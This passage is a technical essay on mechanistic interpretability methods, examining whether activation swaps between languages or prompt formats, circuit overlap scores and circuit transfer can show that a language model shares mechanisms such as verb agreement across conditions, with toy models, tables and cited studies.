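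They then froze each set of directions and tested it on data that isolated each of the three mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for repeating the latest pronoun had an IIA of 0.99 on the data for that mechanism, and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The other two mechanisms were harder to separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for remembering a person's pronoun scored 0.94 on the data meant to isolate stereotypes, while the stereotype directions scored 0.81. Trinley and colleagues concluded that those two mechanisms overlap, which testing each set only on its own mechanism would not have shown.

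Finally, researchers should run swaps in both directions. Putting activations from an English plural sentence into a French singular one should make the model produce "sont". If only one direction works, the later layers can use one language's code in the other but not the reverse, which is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. Swapping singulars into plural sentences also helps, because a disrupted model might produce "are" whatever the source was. In 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues counted two inputs as consistent with the program only if swaps in both directions agreed with it.

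### What overlap can miss

Unlike an overlap score, a swap requires the researcher to predict a particular output. A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the variable has many possible values, such as the sum of two numbers, because a match is less likely to happen by accident. Grammatical number has only two values, so a swap could produce the right verb form by luck fairly often, and the argument depends heavily on the controls.

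Swaps test what a site carries as well as where it is. Suppose one attention head writes number along unrelated directions in English and French, and different neurons in the same MLP read the two signals. Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs could then have an overlap of 1, even though swapping in the activation from a plural French prompt would never change the English verb from "is" to "are". Li and Subramani found low overlap between neurons, so this is a realistic worry. Circuit transfer, which runs the English circuit on French prompts, would not reveal the problem either, because the French activations would still go to the neurons that read them.

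In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book". One variable in their program is the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "book" and "chair". Probes, small classifiers that try to predict the variable from an activation, found it at nearly all the sites the team examined. Swaps worked at only a few sites, and best in the fourth layer, at the position of an adjective. A gradient-based method mostly picked out the same sites as the swaps, but it gave only a number for each site's importance. The swaps were all within-condition, so the experiment doesn't test whether mechanisms are shared, but it does show that a site can contain information that the model never uses there.

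Accuracy is an even weaker guide than overlap. He and colleagues defined the size of a circuit as the smallest number of attention heads whose outputs, when swapped, make the model prefer the source's answer in more than 90 per cent of pairs. On indirect object identification, six models with the GPT-2 small architecture were all between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. OpenAI's original model needed three heads, while the other five needed two. Those five shared a training recipe and differed only in their random seed. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three.

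The difference between two heads and three may be a matter of degree, since a pair of heads that works 89 per cent of the time misses the cut-off and a pair that works 91 per cent of the time passes. When He and colleagues followed one model through the second half of its training with a cut-off of 95 per cent, its circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy hardly changed. The models with two-head and three-head circuits are separate, like the team's recurrent networks, so they show only that equally accurate models can have different circuits.

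### Different routes to the same code

Successful swaps in both directions suggest a shared code for number, and probably shared later components, but the model may compute that code differently in each language. In French, the article shows the number, since "la clé" becomes "les clés". In English, "the" is the same in singular and plural, so the model has to get the number from the noun. One attention head could read "les" and another could read "keys", and both could write the same plural signal at the last position. A swap there would succeed even though the earlier steps differ. An overlap score that covers the whole circuit could detect the difference.

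A high IIA can also mean that the site holds the inputs used to compute a variable, not the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues found an example in 2023 in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences are identical except for one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The program's variable is whether the first word implies the second, and part of the activation in layer 9 appeared to hold it, with an IIA of 1.00. The team then found that this part could itself be split into one piece for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model seemed to store the two words separately in layer 9 and compare them later.

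Suppose a model stores a noun's meaning, including whether it is plural, in the same code at the same site for French and English. Swapping activations at that site from a French prompt into an English one can then make the English verb plural, because the swap changes the noun's number before the model has worked out which noun the verb agrees with. This would show that the two languages share a representation of the noun, but it would be a poor test of whether they share a rule for agreement.

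Swapping activations close to the output may only transfer the finished answer, which is a serious problem when both prompts have the same answer format. For example, "Paris" is the right answer whether the capital of France is requested in an open question or in a few-shot prompt. A late swap from one prompt into the other will produce "Paris" even if the model uses unrelated mechanisms to find the answer in each.

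Part of the solution is to choose a task whose finished answer differs between the two conditions. For verb agreement, a French run that has already produced "sont" internally cannot pass "are" to the English run. The addition example does the same within one condition, because the predicted answer of 12 differs from both the base's 6 and the source's 15.

### Moving the swap through the layers

The other part is to repeat the swap at every layer and relevant position. If English and French share a code for number at the last position, the results across layers should look roughly like this.

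| Layers | Swap only the number directions | Swap the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before number reaches the last position | is | is |
| Middle | are | are or sont |
| Late, after the model has chosen a verb | is | sont |

The middle row is the evidence for a shared code. By the late layers, the base run's verb is already fixed as "is", so swapping the number directions has little effect, while swapping the whole activation gives the French verb. If the two languages have separate codes, swapping the number directions should give "is" in every layer, though swapping the whole activation may still give "sont" in the late layers.

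Geiger and colleagues saw a variable fade in this way in a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The program works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons in each layer, the best IIA for these two variables was 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50, which is chance level, in the third. By then the network had probably combined the two results into its final answer. For a related reason, when Trinley and colleagues swapped whole activations in models with 32 billion parameters or more, they chose the last layer at which the base's pronoun still ranked highest, just before the model's answer is settled.

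Swapping activations at each position in turn can also show which words the model uses. If swaps first transfer the plural at "Les" in French and at "keys" in English, the model gets number from different words in the two languages, even if it later uses the same mechanism for both.

When researchers search many sites, the best of several hundred scores will be partly luck. To measure this effect for sets of attention heads, He and colleagues tested many sets on the same 100 prompts and claimed success if any set passed a cut-off. They put the cut-off half a percentage point above the best set's true score, so any claim of success was false. The method still claimed success 38 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000 prompts. Researchers should therefore choose the site with one group of sentence pairs and report its score on another.

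Even a careful sweep assumes that the middle-layer swap acts through the model's normal mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that an inserted activation can switch on pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive and still produce the predicted output.

### Sharing an interpretation

Some tasks have no obvious variable to swap. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without writing down how either one works. They call two interpretations, or descriptions of an algorithm, equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

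To estimate this, they make variants of the first model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its variants or the second model, and repeat the process with the roles reversed. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. The score, which they call congruity, is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants and 1 if it is equally likely to be closer to the other model.

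Sun and Toneva tested the method on models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 models for each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On indirect object identification, congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits.

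The method can also compare two tasks in one model, which is closer to comparing two conditions. For GPT-2, the congruity between naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word was 0.48 overall, and higher when the next word was a closing bracket or end-of-sentence punctuation. But the method uses a circuit to identify which components are safe to change, so any noise in circuit discovery affects the score.

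A comparison that allows a linear map between two sets of activations sets a different standard from a direct swap. Suppose a model uses the same algorithm for verb agreement in English and French but stores grammatical number along different directions in each. A linear map could turn one set of activations into the other, so the two could count as equivalent, but a direct French-to-English swap would fail. That equivalence may be enough for someone who wants to explain both languages with one algorithm. Someone who has found a direction that controls number in English and wants to use it in French also needs both languages to store number along that direction.

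## The case for distrusting swaps between unlike prompts

A swap can show how a model works only if the altered state is one the model could be in. Inserting the activation for "keys" into a run on "The key near the cabinet" nearly meets this condition, because the two prompts differ by one word and the altered state resembles one that an ordinary English sentence would produce. An activation from "Les clés près de l'armoire" is much less likely to meet it. The language is different, the activation comes after a different number of tokens, and French vectors may be longer or shorter on average than English ones. If the source prompt is a multiple-choice question, the activation may also encode that the answer should be a letter. Even a function vector, which researchers extract to represent only the task, can encode the format too.

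Whether a cross-condition swap produces divergence depends on which vectors the swapped one is compared with. The French vector is within the normal range for everything the model reads, but it may lie far outside the usual range for English text. Sceptics care about the comparison with English because the swap is supposed to show how the model handles English.

### Two toy models

Suppose the state at a site consists of two values, *n* for grammatical number and *l* for language. The later layers compute *D* from them, the score of "are" minus the score of "is", so an English sentence continues with "are" when *D* is above 0.

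In the gate model,

$$D = 2n \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - l/2)$$

English sentences have *l* = 0 and French ones have *l* = 3. Both languages encode number the same way, with *n* = −1 for singular and *n* = +1 for plural. When *l* = 0, the second factor is 1 and *D* is −2 or +2. Inserting the whole French plural state, (*n*, *l*) = (1, 3), into an English singular run reduces the second factor, and therefore *D*, to 0. The French singular state also gives 0. The model then favors neither verb, and a researcher could easily conclude that French stores number in some other way. Swapping only *n* gives *D* = ±2, as an English source would.

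A defender of swaps could answer that the swap should have failed, because the shared-mechanism hypothesis requires shared readers as well as a shared code. The components that choose between "is" and "are" don't respond to number when *l* = 3, so French must rely on other components. But the full swap could also fail in a model with two unrelated codes, so it can't distinguish that model from one with a shared code and separate readers.

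In the side-route model,

$$D = 2n + 2 \cdot \max(0,\; l - 2)$$

English again has *l* = 0 and *n* = ±1. In French, *n* is always −0.5, and *l* is 1 for singular and 3 for plural.

| State inserted into an English run | *n* | *l* | *D* | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English singular | −1 | 0 | −2 | is |
| English plural | +1 | 0 | +2 | are |
| French singular | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | is |
| French plural | −0.5 | 3 | +1 | are |

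Every full swap from French gives the predicted verb, so IIA is 100 per cent, although the model never uses *l* to mark number in English and never uses *n* in French. The term with *l* is a hidden pathway for English sentences. French plurals switch it on, but in French text "sont" would outscore both English verbs, so its effect would go unnoticed. The mismatched control from the previous section passes too, since the French singular gives "is". Swapping from English into French could expose the problem. If French verbs depend on whether *l* is above 2, swapping in an English plural with *l* = 0 will always produce a singular verb.

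A cross-condition swap can fail even when the two conditions share a code, and it can succeed when they don't. The toy models prove only that both errors are possible. How often they happen in real models depends on how far swaps move activations and how the later layers respond.

### How far interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the distance for three common kinds of intervention. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations. They tested it on 100 texts and four token positions in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a set of learned features, and they took 2,000 rebuilt vectors from layer 25 of the same model. For DAS, they used 1,000 swapped activations from a Boundless DAS experiment on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

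For each method, Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with the ordinary ones they were supposed to imitate. They mainly used the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. As a baseline, they measured the distance between ordinary activations and other ordinary activations. All three methods gave distances above this baseline, even in cases where they had produced the right outputs with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong, since the comparison shows only that the activations diverge.

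They also prove that some divergence is almost unavoidable when a researcher replaces some coordinates of an activation and keeps the others. If the ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, for example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Their general theorem is that such exchanges always produce a state within the original set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify.

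For language and number, the theorem's condition is that every value of *n* occurs with every value of *l*. The gate model meets this condition, so swapping *n* always produces an ordinary English state. The side-route model does not, and inserting the French *n* into an English run gives (−0.5, 0), a state that no sentence in either language produces.

None of these measurements covers swaps between languages or prompt formats, so extending them to a French-to-English swap requires an inference. If interventions within one condition already push activations outside their ordinary range, a source prompt that differs in language as well as number should push them further. That seems likely if the range is measured on English text. But a full swap inserts a vector that the model computed on the French prompt, so the distance could be close to the baseline if the reference set includes French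 text. A researcher who wants to measure the shift has to choose the reference set first, and English plurals are the natural choice if the claim is about English.

### When divergence is harmless

Divergence doesn't matter if the later computation ignores it. In the simplest case, the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a weight matrix *W*, and the intervention has added a vector *v* that *W* turns into zero. Then

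$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and everything after this step is unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers. They call *v* behaviourally null for a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the output the same.

They also describe a case in which a site carries two variables and the later layers depend only on the sign of the second. In ordinary runs, the size of the second variable rises and falls with the first. Swapping the second variable from a run where it is +1 into a run where it is normally +5 creates a pair of values that never occur together, but the output stays the same. The side-route model has a similar harmless region. English never has *l* = 1, but the term with *l* is still zero at that value, so the French singular's unusual *l* has no effect.

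Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a French vector can control an English verb, the swap in the side-route model supports it, because the verb does change. The result is misleading only as evidence that English sentences use that route. A vector that has no effect on the final output may still alter a layer in between, which matters for claims about that layer.

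Grant and colleagues suggest finding the ordinary activations closest to the altered one, estimating the flat region they lie in, and isolating the part of the altered activation that lies outside it. They suggest then adding that part to other ordinary activations to see whether the output changes. They present this check as an approximation, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that it did not consistently show whether a swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Nadaf (2026) uses a cruder rule in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying models that score text. If a swap is far from ordinary activations, the rule classifies it as harmless when its effect is small and pernicious when its effect is large. A swap that succeeds through a real shared mechanism also has a large effect, so this rule would flag real shared mechanisms along with false ones.

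### When divergence is pernicious

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway or prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. They illustrate hidden pathways with a small circuit that sorts activations into classes A and B. An activation has four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, which feed three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
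u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

An activation belongs to class A if its units add up to more than 0. Each class has two types of ordinary activation. The intervention takes activations from class B and adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
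| A, type 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, type 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, type 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, type 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, type 1, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, type 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations now count as class A, but the whole effect comes through *u*₃ for type 1 and through *u*₁ for type 2. Class A uses *u*₁, whereas *u*₃ is inactive for every ordinary activation. So only the type 2 success is genuine, though you can't tell this from the outputs alone.

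To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues moved the altered type 1 activation to the nearest point between the two ordinary class-A activations. The sum dropped to 0 and the intervention no longer succeeded. This check is less conclusive than it looks, because the nearest point is the exact average of the two class-A activations, and the circuit doesn't classify that average as class A either.

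A swap can also mislead when two signals normally cancel. In another of their examples, a layer computes *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5*h*₃ + 0.5*h*₄, and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂ on ordinary inputs, so only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect *y*. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with *y* = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with *y* = −1. Swapping only *h*₂ into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, the source's answer. This makes *h*₂ appear to carry the decision, but *y* changed only because the swap broke the cancellation. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

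Delayed harm is harder to catch. Grant and colleagues extended the A and B circuit with a third class, C, and an extra number that depends on the context. On ordinary inputs, the circuit never chooses C while this number is below 1. After the mean-difference intervention, the circuit classifies a type 1 activation as A up to 0.75 and as C above that. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Similarly, a French-to-English swap might work in every "near the cabinet" sentence and fail once a relative clause follows the subject. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the divergence and testing interventions in varied contexts. Nobody can test every context, but the researchers expect a large enough set of tests to be sufficient for many practical projects.

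### Effects that depend on the rest of the run

A further objection applies even when every inserted value is ordinary. The effect of a swapped component may depend on the rest of the run, which comes from the other prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how large this dependence can be. Write *Y*(*r*, *c*) for the output when the component's activation comes from prompt *c* and everything around it from prompt *r*. The interaction is the component's effect in the source run minus its effect in the base run:

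$$\text{INT} = [Y(s,s) - Y(s,b)] - [Y(b,s) - Y(b,b)]$$

Circuit researchers usually start from the prompt that produces the behaviour and insert an activation from an altered prompt. The effect they measure is the component's own effect plus the interaction. Swapping in the other direction measures only the component's own effect, so any difference between the two results equals the interaction.

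One example in the gate model uses the English singular (−1, 0) as base, the French plural (1, 3) as source, and *n* as the component. Changing *n* in the English run moves *D* from −2 to +2, an effect of 4. Changing *n* in the French run has no effect because the gate is closed, so the interaction is −4. With an English plural as the source, the interaction would be 0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

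$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \cdot \lVert\delta_B\rVert \cdot \max \lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

where *δ_M* is how far the component's output differs between the two prompts, and *δ_B* is how far everything that passes around the component at that point differs. The last factor measures how strongly the later layers, *Ψ*, bend between the states involved. If they respond in straight lines, there is no interaction at any distance. If they bend, the possible interaction grows with both distances. In six attention heads of GPT-2 small, the team moved the activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, and the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

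They also ranked the attention heads with and without the interaction and compared the two rankings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt exchanged the names, and 0.509 when it changed the names so that none appeared twice. The task and the model were the same, so the drop must come from the change in altered prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the altered prompt with no repeated name gave a correlation of only 0.15.

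An interaction can cancel most of a single head's effect. One head in GPT-2 small, which copies the correct name to the output, had an effect of 2.58 on its own and an interaction of −2.28, so the usual estimate was 0.29. Groups of heads also interact. Removing all 144 heads in the model lowered the correct name's score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The heads outside the circuit push towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is removed.

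Although all of these prompts are in English and share a format, the result supports the sceptics more directly than the distance measurements do, because a change of language increases both distances in the bound. However, a small interaction doesn't show that a cross-condition swap is sound. In the side-route model, the effects of *n* and *l* add up, so the interaction is zero, yet the full swap still gives a false success. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a large interaction as a sign that a conclusion depends on the prompts, not as an error, because ranking heads without the interaction missed several that the name task needs.

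### Swapping only number

Researchers can reduce the shift in several ways. The table shows *D* after different insertions into an English singular run. A reliable test should give a positive *D* in the gate model, where the languages share a code, and a negative *D* in the side-route model, where they don't.

| What the researcher inserts | Gate model | Side-route model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole English plural | +2 | +2 |
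| Whole French plural | 0 | +1 |
| *n* from the French plural | +2 | −1 |
| French plural minus French singular, added to the base | +2 | −2 |
| The same difference, doubled | +6 | +2 |
| Average of the French plural and a plural from a language that codes number as English does, with *l* = 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Swapping *n* alone gives the right answer in both models, which is the main argument for subspace swaps. But this works only if the chosen direction contains nothing except number, and tests in English may not show whether it does.

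Suppose that in the gate model a researcher picks the direction (0.8, −0.6), which mixes number with language. English activations all have *l* = 0. Swapping an English plural into an English singular moves the state to (0.28, −0.96) and gives *D* = +0.83, while swapping the other way gives −0.29. Both swaps produce the right verb, so IIA within English is 100 per cent. When the source is the French plural instead, its difference from the base is (2, 3). Along the chosen direction, the number part, 1.6, and the language part, −1.8, almost cancel. The state hardly moves, *D* is −2.18 and the model still answers "is". The researcher would wrongly conclude that the two languages don't share a code. Training would probably correct this direction, since pure number gives larger margins in English, but accuracy doesn't measure margins. Including English prompts from several formats and topics would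 help, because more features other than number would vary.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned that a learned direction can also succeed by combining a part of the activation that does not affect the output with a part that is normally dormant.

Grant and colleagues tried to make learned directions less prone to divergence by changing the training. For every swap, they average ordinary activations that already have the values the swap is meant to produce. If the swap should create a plural in an English sentence, this target would be the average of ordinary English plurals. With *ĥ* for the swapped activation and *h*_CL for the target, the added penalty is

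$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The penalty, called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, is small when the swapped activation is close to the target and points the same way. It is added to the usual DAS objective with an adjustable weight.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving the CL loss a small weight reduced the EMD without lowering IIA. The dataset contained few ordinary activations with the required values, so the team had to generate extra inputs. They then tested a version of the CL loss that applies only to the learned directions, using artificial activations from ten classes and a small network that classified them. Training on the outputs alone gave an EMD of 0.032, and training on the CL loss alone gave 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 both times. When they learned the directions on one group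 of classes and tested them on another, the CL loss did better than training on outputs. Across 30 training runs, a higher EMD in training was associated with a lower IIA on the unseen classes, and EMD accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA.

That last result is encouraging for cross-condition tests, which also apply a direction outside the data it came from. But the unseen classes came from the same artificial grid, and the study didn't test a change of language. The penalty shrinks harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. As with ordinary DAS, the training should use only English pairs, so that the distance between French swaps and English plurals can still be used as a measurement afterwards.

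### Transferring a difference

Another repair is to run two French prompts, one plural and one singular, and add the difference between their activations to the English base. Whatever the two French runs share cancels out, including the language, the format and most of the effect of position. This method requires no learned direction. In the gate model the difference is (2, 0), so the English state becomes an ordinary plural. In the side-route model it is (0, 2), which correctly leaves the verb at "is".

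Scaling the difference can change the result in the side-route model, though. Doubling it raises *l* to 4, past the threshold, and the model answers "are". Researchers often multiply such vectors to get a clearer effect, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that scaled activations up to 15 times. A cross-condition result that appears only after scaling is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the result to report is the one obtained with the difference at its natural size.

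Adding a difference to the base can put it in an unusual state, even if the difference isn't scaled up. Grant and colleagues altered the activations in their circuit this way, within one condition, and one of the altered activations activated the silent unit. The method also assumes that grammatical number shifts the activation by the same amount in every sentence. Averaging over many pairs of French sentences removes differences between individual nouns, but it cannot make this assumption true.

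### Averaging over sources

A third approach keeps the whole activation and averages it over several conditions. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), the researchers wanted a model to define a concept in one language after reading about it in others. They took the activation at the last token of each source prompt, averaged these over the source languages, and inserted the result at the last token of a different concept in the target prompt:

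$$h_{\text{inserted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(S_i)$$

Here *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the *k* source prompts. The researchers did this at every layer. If the languages encode the concept in the same way but differ otherwise, averaging preserves the concept and partly cancels the language-specific parts.

The cancellation depends on which languages are in the set. The average in the table has *l* = 1.5, so the gate is still three-quarters closed, and *D* is only +0.5. The more serious limitation is in the side-route column, where French alone should fail but the average passes because the other language contributes a plural that English can read. An average can therefore show that the sources jointly contain something usable, but not that French does, so each language also needs its own swap.

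Averaging may also create a state that no text produces. The average of the two class-A activations in Grant and colleagues' circuit gets a score of 0, even though each of them is clearly class A. Averages also tend to be shorter than the vectors being averaged: two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the average to the typical length of a single activation. It uses the average as a control, taken over many sentences whose output is in one language, which keeps what the sentences have in common and loses the content of any one of them. If the average changes the output as much as the matching sentence's activation does, the effect can't depend on that sentence's content. The study also uses an activation from a different sentence as a control. It copies only the vector at the last token,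 because that position has the same meaning in both prompts.

### Comparing with swaps inside one condition

Within-condition swaps don't reduce the shift, but they set a ceiling and let researchers compare effect sizes. In the side-route model, the French plural reaches *D* = +1 while the English plural reaches +2. Both count as correct, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal this warning sign.

The comparison doesn't show why a French source does worse. An English source and an English base differ by one word, so the within-condition ceiling comes from a much smaller shift. If the English source succeeds and the French one fails, the cause could equally be separate codes or a closed gate. Comparing the full swap with a subspace swap or a transferred difference is more useful, because in the gate model the swap no longer fails when *l* keeps its English value.

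A swap between languages may also correct an output only because the inserted activation carries the answer, and controls in the source language can help detect this. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, and inserted the English activations into the other run. It repeated the swap with activations from unrelated English questions that had the same target answer. If the unrelated question also corrected the output, it treated the case as inconclusive.

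*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes closest to measuring a shift effect across languages. It swapped activations between separate models, each trained on one language, using prompts that asked for the capitals of countries. The baseline was swaps between two prompts in the target language, and each comparison covered 870 pairs of different facts. The researchers translated activations between the models with a learned map, either one that could only rotate them or an affine map that could also add a constant. The affine map did change the probability of the inserted country's capital, but the researchers traced this to a uniform bias that didn't depend on which country they had inserted, and left it out of their main comparison. This shows that a cross-language intervention can change the measured score without transferring the fact, though part of the bias may come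 from the map itself, so the result doesn't show how large the shift would be inside a single bilingual model.

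## Whether shared parts predict that one circuit can replace another

The case for overlap scores assumes that two circuits that share most of their parts do the same thing. Researchers can test this by running the circuit from one condition on prompts from the other.

### Running a circuit on another condition's prompts

To find out whether an English agreement circuit also works in French, a researcher takes the list of edges found in English and runs the model on "Les clés près de l'armoire". Let *i* be 1 for an edge on the English list and 0 for any other edge. The input to each component *v* is then

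$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where *z_u* is what component *u* sends in this run and *z'_u* is what it sends on the matching French singular, "La clé près de l'armoire". Edges on the list carry the plural and all others carry the singular. If the model still prefers "sont" to "est" about as strongly as it does when intact, the English circuit transfers to French.

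Circuit transfer takes only the list of edges from the other language. Every activation comes from French sentences, so the method avoids the divergence that swapping activations between languages can cause. But it can't show that the languages share a code.

The overlap score between two circuits is the same in both directions, even when only one of them can replace the other. Suppose the English circuit has 100 edges, and the French one has the same 100 plus 200 more. Their overlap score is 100/300 = 0.33. The French circuit should work on English prompts because it contains the whole English circuit, but the English circuit may lack edges needed for French prompts. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 also score 0.33 (50/150), and it's possible that neither works on the other's prompts.

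### How well overlap predicts transfer

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) provide the best evidence for the overlap view in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced EAP-IG. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85 per cent of the behaviour and ran it on the other eight tasks. The tasks included verb agreement, naming a country from its capital, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The overlap between two circuits correlated with their faithfulness on each other's tasks at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges.

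The correlation depends heavily on which tasks the team compared. Most pairs were unrelated, with edge overlaps often between 0.05 and 0.15 and faithfulness near zero when one circuit ran on the other's task. The team had no guarantee that any of their original tasks would transfer, so they added three that probably would. Two were variants of the year task, such as "The ring's price ranges from $ 1741 to $17", and the third reversed the capital task. Edge overlap was about 0.4 among the year tasks and between the two capital tasks, and these circuits transferred well. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between closely related and unrelated tasks. It could be this high even if overlap did not predict transfer for the pairs in between.

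For those pairs, overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could replace the other. The circuit for naming a country and the circuit for naming a category (as in "diamonds, and other", which calls for "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two of the year variants had a similar node overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the category circuit did better because it is much larger.

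Another problem is that the score counts every edge equally. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the one from the input to the first MLP is essential for verb agreement. An older gradient method ranked this edge too low, which is partly why its agreement circuits failed completely at every size below 1,000 edges. Two circuits could share nearly all their edges and behave very differently if only one contained that edge.

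*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* comes closer to a change of condition, because its 32 variants keep the task and change its wording, difficulty or subject matter. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in each of several boxes, and the model must name the object in one of them. For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested the resulting circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit fell short of that other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models.

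| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap doesn't distinguish the first two rows, which contain 129 of the 136 pairs. The third row is lower, as the overlap view predicts, but its median is based on only seven pairs. The results also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs.

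Overlap predicted transfer better when only one feature of the prompt changed, step by step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers varied which of eight entities the prompt asked about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. Transfer also weakened as the positions got further apart. The circuit for the first entity had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

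### The same function from different edges

Low overlap between circuits can come from the search that found them rather than from a difference in the model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The prompt contains five random tokens followed by a sixth, then ten other tokens, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They changed only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, so the required computation stayed the same. They drew three samples of prompts from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they then found 75 circuits, one for each sample in each model, by removing edges that barely affected the output.

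Circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. The 0.37 is weak evidence that the largest model copies rare and common words in different ways, because its circuits from two samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. Across the five models, overlap was 0.013 to 0.032 lower between bands than within a band.

To test function, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They then added the edges found only for one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Their measure is

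$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band the edges came from}}$$

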